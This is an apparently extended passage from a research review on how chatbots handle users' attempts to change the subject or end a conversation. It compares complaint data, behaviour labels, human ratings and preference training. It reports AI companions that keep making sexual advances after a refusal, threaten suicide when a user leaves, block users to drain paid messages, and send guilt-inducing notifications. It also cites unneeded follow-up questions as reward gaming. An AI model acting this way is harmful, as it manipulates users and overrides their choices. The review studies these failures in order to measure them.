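Chen and Hiniker (2026) give more detail about individual cases in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Most participants used companion apps, but some had formed relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

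One participant told her companion to stop making sexual remarks. It apologised and then began again, so a test that scored only the next reply would count the apology as yielding.

When the same participant tried to end the relationship, the companion threatened suicide. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing that role. But the participant didn't know the book, and the threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again. Even if a user has agreed to play out a stormy romance, an app can let them leave without making them responsible for the character's distress.

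Some of the cases that Chen and Hiniker describe as coaxing are milder. One companion told a student who was leaving for school to enjoy his day and report back that evening. That reply invites him to return but lets him go, so it would count as yielding. Other companions made it harder to stay away. One sent notifications to a participant's phone asking why she was with another person and not with it. These arrived outside any conversation, so a test limited to replies would miss them.

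Conflict can also be profitable. One participant's companion would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. This used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to send more. The usual measures would count this as high engagement.

### What complaints can't show about frequency

The 177 Replika reviews make up 22.1% of the confirmed harassment complaints, 0.5% of the negative reviews and 0.1% of all reviews collected. These percentages don't measure how often Replika persisted after a refusal, because calculating that rate requires the total number of refusals, including those that Replika complied with and reviewers didn't mention.

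Ranking products by complaint counts can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose users of one app refuse something 10 million times, and the chatbot persists after 1% of refusals. Users of a smaller app refuse 100,000 times, and its chatbot persists after 20%. If one in 1,000 cases of persistence leads to a complaint in a review, the larger app gets 100 complaints and the smaller one gets 20, although the smaller app's chatbot is 20 times as likely to persist.

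People also choose whether to complain, and Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that reviews over-represent bad experiences. But many people who have a bad experience delete the app without writing anything, and GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints, since the annotators checked only those it flagged. The first error overstates how common bad experiences are and the other two understate it, but the reviews don't show which effect is larger.

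Reviews are more useful for tracking changes over time. Complaints about harassment peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars, and fell sharply after the developers restricted sexual content. The paper's timeline puts the peak in December 2022, but another passage gives December 2023, which is after its data end. Press coverage may have encouraged some people to complain, but a change in the product is more likely to be the main cause.

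Interviews have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and people who felt ashamed may not have taken part. One suicide threat among 16 people shows that such a reply can happen, but isn't enough to infer a rate of 6%.

Collecting far more accounts doesn't solve this. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers' use of companions, including some about unwanted romantic or sexual turns. Their search deliberately favoured posts that mentioned both attachment and distress, so the share of quotations on any problem partly reflects the search.

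Complaints in user reviews are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often a behavior occurs. The farewell audit sent a polite goodbye after four exchanges and examined only the next reply, so it could not have found an apology followed by another advance, a notification the next day, or a threat at the end of a long relationship. Researchers could turn each of these complaints into a script with a fixed number of refusals. For example, an adult test account could set the relationship to "friend", reject the first advance, change the subject, and record any further advances in the next 20 replies. Repeating this on several apps would show how often the advances continue.

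## A comparison of behaviour counts with human ratings

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) scored the same 400 conversations with behaviour counts and with ratings, so its results show where the two can differ. Ratings are cheaper to collect, so there would be little need to count refusals if people reliably gave poor ratings to chatbots that carry on after a refusal.

The four chatbots (Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora) date from 2021 or earlier. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison of methods is still useful. Forty-six students chatted with them about whatever they liked. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Paid raters who hadn't taken part then judged the transcripts in four ways:

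- a yes-or-no label for each of 16 behaviours on every chatbot reply, a method called ABC-Eval
- a rating of every reply from one to five on eight dimensions, including relevance, proactivity and overall quality
- a rating of the whole conversation on the same dimensions
- a choice between two conversations on the same dimensions

### Four labels for topic control

Four of the 16 labels are relevant to topic control. This is how they would probably apply to the sample dialogue.

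| Label | The chatbot's reply... | Turn 4 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | ignores what the user just said | No | No |
| Irrelevant | interrupts the current topic with unrelated information | Yes, if the speech is the current topic | No |
| Follow-up | explores, develops or asks about the user's last message | Debatable | Yes |
| Topic switch | introduces a new topic | No | No |

Only "irrelevant" could apply to turn 4's return to day one, and only if the rater accepts that turn 3 had already changed the topic. Turn 4 doesn't count as "ignore", because "Happy to help with the speech!" responds to the user, or as "topic switch", because Lisbon isn't new.

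The labels also don't record whether the user had tried to redirect the conversation. A chatbot that ignores a remark about the weather gets the same label as one that ignores "Let's talk about something else." Raters labelled about 10% of replies as ignoring the user and 16% as irrelevant, but these are shares of all replies, not of replies to redirections.

### Agreement on labels, ratings and choices

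Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, compared two people's labels for 1,634 of the replies. The two agreed on 92.0% of replies for "ignore" and 85.4% for "irrelevant". With two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha follows almost exactly from the F1 scores:

alpha ≈ F1 for "yes" + F1 for "no" − 1

This gives 0.616 + 0.955 − 1 ≈ 0.57 for "ignore" and 0.543 + 0.913 − 1 ≈ 0.46 for "irrelevant". When one person labelled a reply as ignoring the user, the other did too about 62% of the time. The analysis left out "follow-up" and "topic switch".

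Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) report in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* that the same pool of paid raters agreed less about most ratings. The table gives the raters' alphas and how many of the six chatbot pairs differed statistically significantly under each method.

| Dimension | Alpha, conversation ratings | Alpha, choices | Pairs told apart, reply ratings | Pairs told apart, conversation ratings | Pairs told apart, choices |
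|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.44 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Proactivity | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.47 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Raters agreed more on both labels than on relevance ratings. Their agreement on "irrelevant" was only slightly higher than on choices between paired conversations, and the alphas for those choices come from only 54 pairs. The comparison is also rough because a label applies to one reply, while a rating applies to a whole conversation.

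Some of the labels' advantage may come from training. Before using the four topic labels, raters practised on three conversations, saw an explanation of each mistake, and had to mislabel fewer than three replies in the last conversation. Splitting the work into small tasks seems to have helped too. In pilot tests, agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after tasks were limited to four labels each.

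### Telling chatbots apart

"Follow-up" and "topic switch" each distinguished the chatbots in five of the six pairs, more than any of the ratings or choices in the table. "Ignore" and "irrelevant" did so in only two, but they aren't necessarily insensitive, since the chatbots may have ignored users about equally often.

The results for the labels may look stronger than they are. The significance test compared shares of replies as if each reply were independent evidence, but replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that pooled turns can therefore carry much less information than their number suggests. The test used 32 conversations per chatbot, or about 480 replies. If the correlation between replies in a conversation were 0.1, those replies would be worth only

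480 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 200

independent ones. Some of the differences might then disappear. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating one rate per conversation and comparing those.

### Labels left out because ratings don't reflect them

Finch and colleagues also tested which measures best predicted overall quality, as rated by the students who had chatted with the models. Behaviour labels generally predicted it better than the corresponding ratings by outsiders, and choices predicted it worst. The "ignore" and "irrelevant" labels were both substantially related to quality, and each added information that the other labels lacked.

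The nine labels found most informative about quality include "ignore" and "irrelevant" but not "follow-up" or "topic switch", two of the best labels for telling chatbots apart. Five other labels also fell outside the nine, including offensive language, which was too rare to explain much.

Choosing behaviour labels by how well they predict ratings makes sense for predicting ratings, but it is circular for measuring topic control. If raters overlook a behaviour, this method will drop its label, along with the evidence that they overlooked it. A weak average relationship between a behaviour and ratings can also conceal two opposite effects. A new topic may help a stalled conversation but annoy a user who has just asked a question. Analysing topic switches that follow user redirections separately from other switches would reveal this.

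Ratings of proactivity raise a related problem. Chatbots score highly if their replies "actively and appropriately move the conversation along different topics", but raters may differ on what is appropriate. One rater could credit turn 4 for keeping the travel plan moving, while another could mark it down for overriding the user. Such differences may help explain the low agreement on proactivity.

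### How an average hides an ignored request

Suppose a chatbot gives 15 replies in a conversation. A rater would give 14 of them five points and the other, which ignores a request to change the subject, one point. The average is

(14 × 5 + 1) / 15 ≈ 4.73

so the ignored request costs the chatbot 0.27 points. Finch and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of one point, 100 conversations per chatbot are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 points. By the same calculation, detecting 0.27 points would take about 220 conversations per chatbot, even if the failure occurred in every conversation.

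If only one conversation in five contained a redirection, the average loss in ratings would be about 0.05 points, and the number of conversations needed would rise to about 5,500. Counting failures to yield would require far fewer. In 100 conversations, a chatbot that always ignored redirections would fail in all 20 that contained one, and a chatbot that always yielded would fail in none.

Raters don't have to weigh every reply equally, so one infuriating reply could sharply lower their rating of a whole conversation, but the rating wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

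Ratings are quicker. Rating a whole conversation on all eight dimensions took a median of 2.8 minutes, while applying the four topic labels took about 5.6 minutes, judging from the payment for that task. Labelling only replies to redirections would take less time, but someone would first have to find the redirections.

### Raters who took part and raters who only read

The 2023 study of rater groups compared ratings from 46 students who had used the chatbots with ratings from three groups who only read the conversations: eight other students, 32 paid raters and three chatbot developers. On overall quality, the students who had used the chatbots agreed with the paid raters at an alpha of 0.23, and the paid raters agreed with one another at only 0.29. Most of the disagreement would therefore probably exist even if everyone had the same point of view, so it is only weak evidence that outsiders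 misjudge what users experience.

Averaging over many conversations removes much of this noise. The groups other than the developers usually agreed on the gap between any two chatbots to within about 0.2 standard deviations. The developers often differed from the other groups by more than 0.4, partly because they saw larger gaps between the chatbots. Choices between conversations depended more on who was judging. With only three developers and four chatbots, these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

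Finch and colleagues recommend outside raters for the more objective dimensions, such as whether a chatbot contradicts itself. Whether a reply returns to Lisbon is similarly objective. But only the user knows whether "Nice, thanks" was a hint to move on, so outside raters could miss some redirections. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) questions the common assumption that outside raters can measure a user's experience from a transcript.

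One solution is to ask users two questions about each reply. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven people, who held 200 conversations with language models and answered yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred. For topic control, the questions could be "Did it go back to the old topic?" and "Did you want it to?" The answers would separate welcome from unwelcome persistence.

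In a pilot of only seven conversations, three outsiders correctly predicted 74% to 81% of the participants' yes-or-no preferences, though some of these predictions were lucky guesses. They correctly predicted 50% to 72% of the participants' choices between two replies, where guessing would give 50%.

### Staying on a topic in the Alexa Prize

Some evidence seems to favour chatbots that stay on one topic. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, by Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, analysed a month of conversations from the 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon customers talked to 15 university chatbots. Customers rated each conversation from one to five on whether they would like to chat with that bot again.

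A program assigned a topic to every message. The researchers defined topic depth as the average length of runs of two or more consecutive exchanges in which the user and the chatbot stayed on the same topic. Across the 15 chatbots, depth had a correlation of 0.71 with average ratings, compared with 0.58 for conversation length. With so few chatbots, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.30 to 0.90 and 0.09 to 0.84, so depth may not be the better predictor.

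The correlation between topic depth and user ratings doesn't show that staying on a topic causes satisfaction. A capable chatbot makes fewer mistakes, which pleases users and gives them less reason to change the subject. The share of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies predicted ratings about as well as depth did, with a correlation of −0.72. In Khatri, Goel and colleagues' *Contextual Topic Modeling for Dialog Systems*, depth had a correlation of 0.80 with annotators' scores for coherence and 0.77 with their scores for how interesting the replies were and how much they wanted to continue.

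Depth partly avoids rewarding a chatbot for persisting with a topic, because both messages in an exchange have to be on the same topic. If the user asks about politics and the chatbot keeps talking about music, the run ends. But a user's brief acknowledgement counts as staying on the topic. In Guo and colleagues' example, the chatbot tells a user about Bob Dylan, and the user says "Cool". The chatbot then offers more about Dylan, which extends the run on music from two exchanges to three, even though the user declines and asks for politics instead.

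A chatbot's measured depth also increases when users give in to a topic they didn't ask for. Khatri and colleagues print an exchange in which a user asks to talk about politics, and the chatbot says that sounds good, then suggests Gucci. The user says yes, and the next exchange counts towards the chatbot's depth on fashion, as would any further exchange on that topic.

A fairer version would record who chose each topic and end the run at the user's first redirection. Researchers could then check whether depth still predicts ratings when the chatbot chose the topic. To find out whether persistence itself raises or lowers ratings, they would need to randomly assign the same chatbot to persist or yield.

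Topic measures also revealed repetition that the ratings did not. Two of the chatbots had similar average ratings, 3.06 and 3.13, but the first used 3,022 different topic words over the month and the second used only 904. The second also repeated each word more than twice as often as the first. Most customers talked to a given chatbot only a few times, so they couldn't tell that it was raising the same subjects with everyone. Likewise, one person's rating can't show whether a chatbot ignored a request by accident or does so regularly.

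### Labels and ratings for newer models

Recent studies also tend to find better agreement on narrow yes-or-no questions than on broad ratings. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, the kappa between people and an automated judge was 0.68 for whether a task had succeeded and 0.53 for dialogue quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each reply. On the quarter of items where all five agreed, an automated judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for yes-or-no judgements and 0.63 for ratings. Part of that gap arises because a rating scale has more possible wrong answers.

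Human choices between conversations are sometimes much less reliable, even though developers also use such choices to train models. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outside raters chose which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying, or said the dialogues were about the same. The paired raters agreed only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19).

Labelling single turns doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree. For *DistressBench*, clinicians' labels for individual turns had a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for their judgements of the final reply. In Kamoi and colleagues' study of simulated meetings and debates, five annotators' counts of off-topic turns correlated at 0.42 and their counts of evasive answers at 0.36. Their ratings of whole conversations correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.44 for collaborativeness and 0.52 for consistency.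 Agreement probably depends more on a clear definition and a visible behaviour than on the yes-or-no format.

An automated judge can also miss a user's change of topic, which is the mistake it is supposed to detect. In 2023, GPT-3.5 labelled 696 of the 1,634 ABC-Eval replies as ignoring the user, while people labelled about 170. In one conversation, the user switched from discussing workouts to asking for the chatbot's favourite colour, and the chatbot said blue. GPT-3.5 labelled this answer off topic because it was still judging replies against the earlier discussion. Newer models are far better, but researchers should still include abrupt changes of topic when they check a judge against human labels.

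Ratings and counts can rank even current models very differently. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) found a correlation of only 0.23 between dialogue-quality scores and task completion. An agent could therefore rank well on dialogue quality without being especially good at completing the user's task.

Conversations with similar ratings can also differ in behaviour. Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on human conversations and had it write new ones. The model's conversations scored 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, while the human ones scored 5.2 and 5.7. Turn-by-turn labels showed that the model repeated itself much more than the human speakers did, sometimes having one speaker agree again and again.

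*UXBench Pro* (2026) gives a more favourable result for ratings. Its quality scores ranked assistants in much the same order as their resolution rates, the share of simulated users whose problems they resolved (correlation 0.86). But resolution rates were almost unrelated to how often the simulated users gave up (0.11).

Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with an offer, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest assistant. It had both the most satisfied exits (152) and the most abandoned conversations (47). The rules for when simulated users stop may explain part of this pattern. Offers may also help some users and drive others away, and these effects could cancel out in an average rating. A study could help test this explanation by separating users who accepted an offer from those who declined it, and recording whether the assistant then repeated the offer.

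## What preference training does to the way models check understanding

Developers use choices between replies to train models as well as to rank them. In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then adjust the model to write more replies like the chosen ones. A common method starts with a reward model, a program that learns to predict the choices by giving each reply a score, *r*. It assumes that

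P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The dialogue model then learns to write replies with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the dialogue model on the pairs themselves.

Suppose voters take one point off turn 4 of the sample dialogue for going back to Lisbon, but add one and a half for its warm "Happy to help with the speech!" They would then prefer turn 4 to a plain "How long should it be?" about 62% of the time, and training would encourage more replies like it. It is unknown whether real votes work this way, but researchers have tested how preference training affects a related behaviour, checking what the user means.

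### Grounding acts

Grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured three grounding acts:

- acknowledging, with a turn such as "I see" that does nothing else
- clarifying, which means asking what the other person meant
- following up, which means asking for more about something already understood

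Putting "OK" in front of a question helps distinguish follow-ups from clarifications. "OK, how long should it be?" sounds natural, so turn 6 is a follow-up. "OK, do you mean your own wedding?" sounds odd, so that question is a clarification.

The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model versions, with an average F1 of 0.89 against human labels. Two of the researchers had produced those human labels, reaching a kappa of 0.72 only after discussing their disagreements.

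The table gives the percentage of turns with each act.

| Setting | Follow-ups: model / people | Acknowledgements: model / people | Clarifications: model / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8 / 27.9 | 1.1 / 12.9 | 0.0 / 3.1 |
| English lessons | 11.6 / 12.0 | 5.7 / 16.6 | 0.6 / 3.8 |
| Charity appeals | 1.7 / 8.2 | 1.8 / 6.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's turns were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gaps in the table average 73% (48% for follow-ups, 76% for acknowledgements and 95% for clarifications). The gap also depends on the setting, since GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did.

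The model also rarely used these acts at the same points as people. In the emotional-support conversations, its kappa with the human supporters was 0.12 for follow-ups and close to zero for the other two acts. But other people who took the supporters' place had kappas of only 0.30 to 0.48, so there is often more than one reasonable moment to ask.

### The effect of preference training

To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. The first stage, in which the model imitated example conversations, had no consistent effect on how well its grounding acts agreed with people's. The second stage used DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of synthetic preferences. Agreement fell as this stage went on, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89.

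Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding acts, but their figures for Mistral in the emotional-support conversations are more complicated.

| Act | People | Before DPO | After DPO | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

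The total rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of turns. Mistral acknowledged more and followed up less, and its timing became less like people's. Some decline was likely anyway, because DPO started from the version that agreed best with people, probably partly by luck. A steady decline over ten versions is harder to explain by luck, although all ten came from a single training run.

Results from a second set of models, based on Llama 7B and trained on real people's choices, support the same conclusion about timing. Kappa fell by 42.5% after DPO and by 39.0% after training with a reward model. The number of grounding acts fell much less, by 12.1% and 7.0%.

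The choices themselves offer one explanation. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies, a reply with a question beat one without it about 42% of the time:

0.138 × 0.816 / (0.138 × 0.816 + 0.184 × 0.862) ≈ 0.42

The reply with a question was even less likely to win if some prompts tended to draw questions from both replies. The question may not have caused the loss, since a weak reply might include one only because the model had no good answer. The count also includes questions of every kind, so it is some evidence that ending with "Shall I plan day one?" doesn't win votes.

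A model can ask more questions and still keep control of the topic, as turn 4 shows. These results from 2023 models show that preference training can change when a model checks its understanding. They don't show whether it can also get a model to give up that control, or why some small models elaborate after "got it".

### Early trouble and later trouble

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined what users do when grounding fails. They compared logs of OpenAI models (WildChat and Bing Chat) with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, with an average F1 of 0.75 against human labels.

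Users repaired a misunderstanding or reworded a failed request in about 23% of their turns with the models, compared with 7% with the human assistants. Differences between the users' tasks could explain part of that gap. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. But models and human assistants both asked for clarification in about 2% of turns. The headline finding that models clarify three times less often than people comes from comparing models with their users, who have a different role.

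Early trouble predicted more trouble. In WildChat, the chance of a repair or rewording was 12% at first, but 30% if the previous user turn had been one. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, but they could also arise if some requests are simply harder than others. Suppose a fifth of conversations have a 40% chance of trouble at every turn and the rest have a 5% chance. The overall rate is 12%, but after one instance of trouble it is

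(0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.05²) / 0.12 ≈ 0.28

even though no failure has caused another. The researchers also trained a program to predict trouble from the user's message alone, before any reply. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the request itself gives some warning.

A count limited to single conversations would miss users who try again in a new one. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions from returning users began by repairing or rewording a request made within the previous 30 minutes. If a model never yields, the logs could therefore show two short conversations with no redirection in either.

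The researchers used their prediction program to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. When the benchmark called for a question, models from 2024 and early 2025 asked the expected kind only 2.2% of the time. The expectation is sometimes debatable. For example, one request is for a short name for a technical blog, and a model that only suggested good names would fail.

### Human and machine coaches

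*DIGITAL COACH* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of checking in a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. The study compared 72 recorded sessions in which human experts taught beginners to use software such as Excel and Blender with 36 later sessions in which Gemini coached ten other learners.

| | Human coaches | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that direct the learner to act | 37% | 63% |
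| Turns that give information | 29% | 14% |
| Turns that ask for information | 7% | 2% |
| Learner's average score before and after | 33% → 88% | 13% → 45% |

Three annotators agreed well on turn types, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, and GPT-5.4 then labelled the full dataset. The test scores are harder to compare because the learners coached by the model started from a lower level. Human coaches could also draw on the learner's screen, but the model could not.

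Chen and colleagues found 294 breakdowns in the model's sessions. In 93 of them (31.6%), the model repeated an instruction instead of diagnosing the problem or suggesting something else. It told one learner to click a button that didn't exist, and kept repeating the instruction. Repeating an instruction after the learner has reported a problem is persistence after a correction, but the 93 breakdowns also include other cases. There is also no total number of corrections to compare them with, and no equivalent figure for human coaches.

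The study didn't vary preference training, so it can't show whether that training made the model so directive. Another possible cause is the model's short context. It offered guidance every 20 seconds but worked with only the last ten seconds of context, so it may not have had access to its previous instruction. In a separate test with six models, describing the human coaching methods in the prompt barely changed how the models coached.

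### Finding redirections in chat logs

Existing logs contain many corrections and complaints that could help train models to yield. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled such messages by hand, including requests to reword or complete an answer. Three other papers used language models for the labelling: *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table shows shares of users' messages after the first in each conversation.

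| Source | Data | New requests | Corrections, complaints and new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34 WildChat conversations | Not labelled separately | At least 80%, including a little praise |
| Jin and colleagues (2025) | WildChat | 55% | 43% |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | About 70% | 17% |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | 2,155 newly collected conversations | 17% | 4% |

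The first three sources use the same collection of logs, so much of their disagreement must come from definitions. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer was inadequate. Another coder could treat it as the next step in the task, which is how *ThoughtTrace* classified 76% of follow-ups. *ThoughtTrace* participants were also paid to complete ten-minute tasks, often with newer models, which may have needed less correction.

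Automatic detection of feedback is a weak point. Two people who judged whether messages were feedback agreed with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correctly marked. More than 60% of all the labelled messages were feedback, so marking messages at random would have been about as precise.

A new request or correction is also not necessarily a redirection. Many new requests come after a task is finished, when the model has nothing left to continue.

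Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how models reply to complaints. They used a reward model to compare the original model's answers before and after a complaint. When the reward model's input included the complaint, the later answer scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS, a collection of chats mostly with weaker models, and 74% of the time in WildChat. Leaving the complaint out lowered the LMSYS figure to 25%. An answer written to satisfy a correction can therefore score worse when it is judged only against the original request. Some of those low scores may be fair, since a reply to "Now label the y-axis" makes little sense as an answer to the first message.

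Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found the same problem when models revised faulty answers. With real users' feedback, a larger model fixed 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without it. A smaller model fixed 53%, compared with 26%. But a judge that saw only the original question often failed to choose the better revision. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also call a tie, so it may not have preferred the faulty revision in all the other cases.

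The result for real feedback is uncertain because the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed poorly with a person (kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On those answers, the judge chose the only fixed revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

### Does training on corrections help?

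Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. Compared with training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, this generally helped on short, simple questions but hurt on longer ones. With WildChat data, one model scored 31.8 on the harder benchmark with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

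Jin and colleagues (2025) had more success by training on pairs of original and rewritten answers. Their model's win rate against the original ChatGPT answers was 52.0%, compared with 46.3% when the rewriting model wasn't given the feedback. Most of the benefit depended on filtering out rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Filtered rewrites raised performance by about 18 to 23 points, while unfiltered ones raised it by only about three. If the reward model scores yielding too low, the filter could discard examples that would teach a model to yield.

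Training on users' visible reactions is also limited because many users don't express their dissatisfaction. In *ThoughtTrace*, participants privately recorded what they thought of each reply. Their notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while their messages in the same conversations contained 450. Recording thoughts may have made people more critical, but the gap supports the earlier warning against treating a lack of protest as consent. Training on the notes produced a win rate of 48.1% on a standard benchmark, compared with 43.6% for training on the messages.

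Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 user reactions. It scored 69.7% on a difficult test designed to detect biases towards length and style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model. But they treated a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. Turn 4 of the sample dialogue could therefore have received a good score if the user had given in and asked about day one, though it would have received a bad one if the user had replied "Leave Lisbon". A model trained this way might learn to persist with users who tend to give in.

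Longer conversations don't reliably indicate satisfaction either. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers' chats with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive chats. A change of subject may provide no signal. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asked for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, and the training method barely changed the model.

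### Why votes on single replies may miss the problem

Developers normally collect a preference only for the reply to the last message in a conversation, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *MUSIC* (2025) describes widely used preference datasets as mostly single exchanges or longer conversations that differ only in the final turn.

Voters can still notice persistence. A voter who has just read "Can we work on my wedding speech instead?" can see that turn 4 goes back to Lisbon. A voter judging turn 2 is more likely to miss its effect, because the model's offer to plan day one may look helpful and the user hasn't yet had to ask twice to leave the subject.

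The evidence is mixed on whether closing questions make a reply more likely to be preferred. In UltraFeedback they seem to have made it less likely, but developers of newer models have had to discourage them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes unneeded follow-up questions as a way of gaming the preference reward, and the developers penalised them. The questions had come from training data about collaboration, so preference training may have preserved the habit without creating it. The developers also penalised length because their reward model gave longer replies higher scores.

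*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes a counselling example in which someone remembers having ice cream with their wife. A model trained only on a preference reward asks about the couple's first date, then offers to talk about family or something else instead. When training also penalizes such habits, the model asks one question about the outing. A few examples can't show how common the habit is, but researchers could estimate that with a yes-or-no test such as the one in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks for cliffhangers and other uncalled-for ways of extending a conversation.

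The argument that preference training encourages persistence therefore has some well-supported steps and some gaps.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Most votes concern one reply | Supported by descriptions of common datasets |
| Few of those votes follow a redirection away from an open offer | Inference, since nobody seems to have counted them |
| Longer replies win more votes | Supported for some reward models, but developers can correct for it |
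| Closing offers win more votes | Conflicting |
| Offers steer the next turn | Plausible, since ChatGPT users followed about 43% of its suggestions, but they may have wanted to anyway |
| Preference training makes models persist more after redirections | Untested |

Longer training examples may help. *TurnWise* (2026) found that training on synthetic multi-turn conversations improved models' multi-turn performance, which single-turn tests didn't fully capture. But in *AIR* (2025), adding earlier turns to preference data raised the score on the second turn of a benchmark by only 0.7 and didn't improve single-turn results. The benchmark wasn't designed to test redirections, so the effect on yielding could be larger.

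An experiment could test the last step. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on choices between the same pairs of replies. Voters for one copy would see only the two replies, while voters for the other would also see how each conversation continued after the user tried to change the subject. If both copies then stayed on the old subject equally often when a user first tried to change it, the voters' limited view would be an unlikely cause of that persistence.
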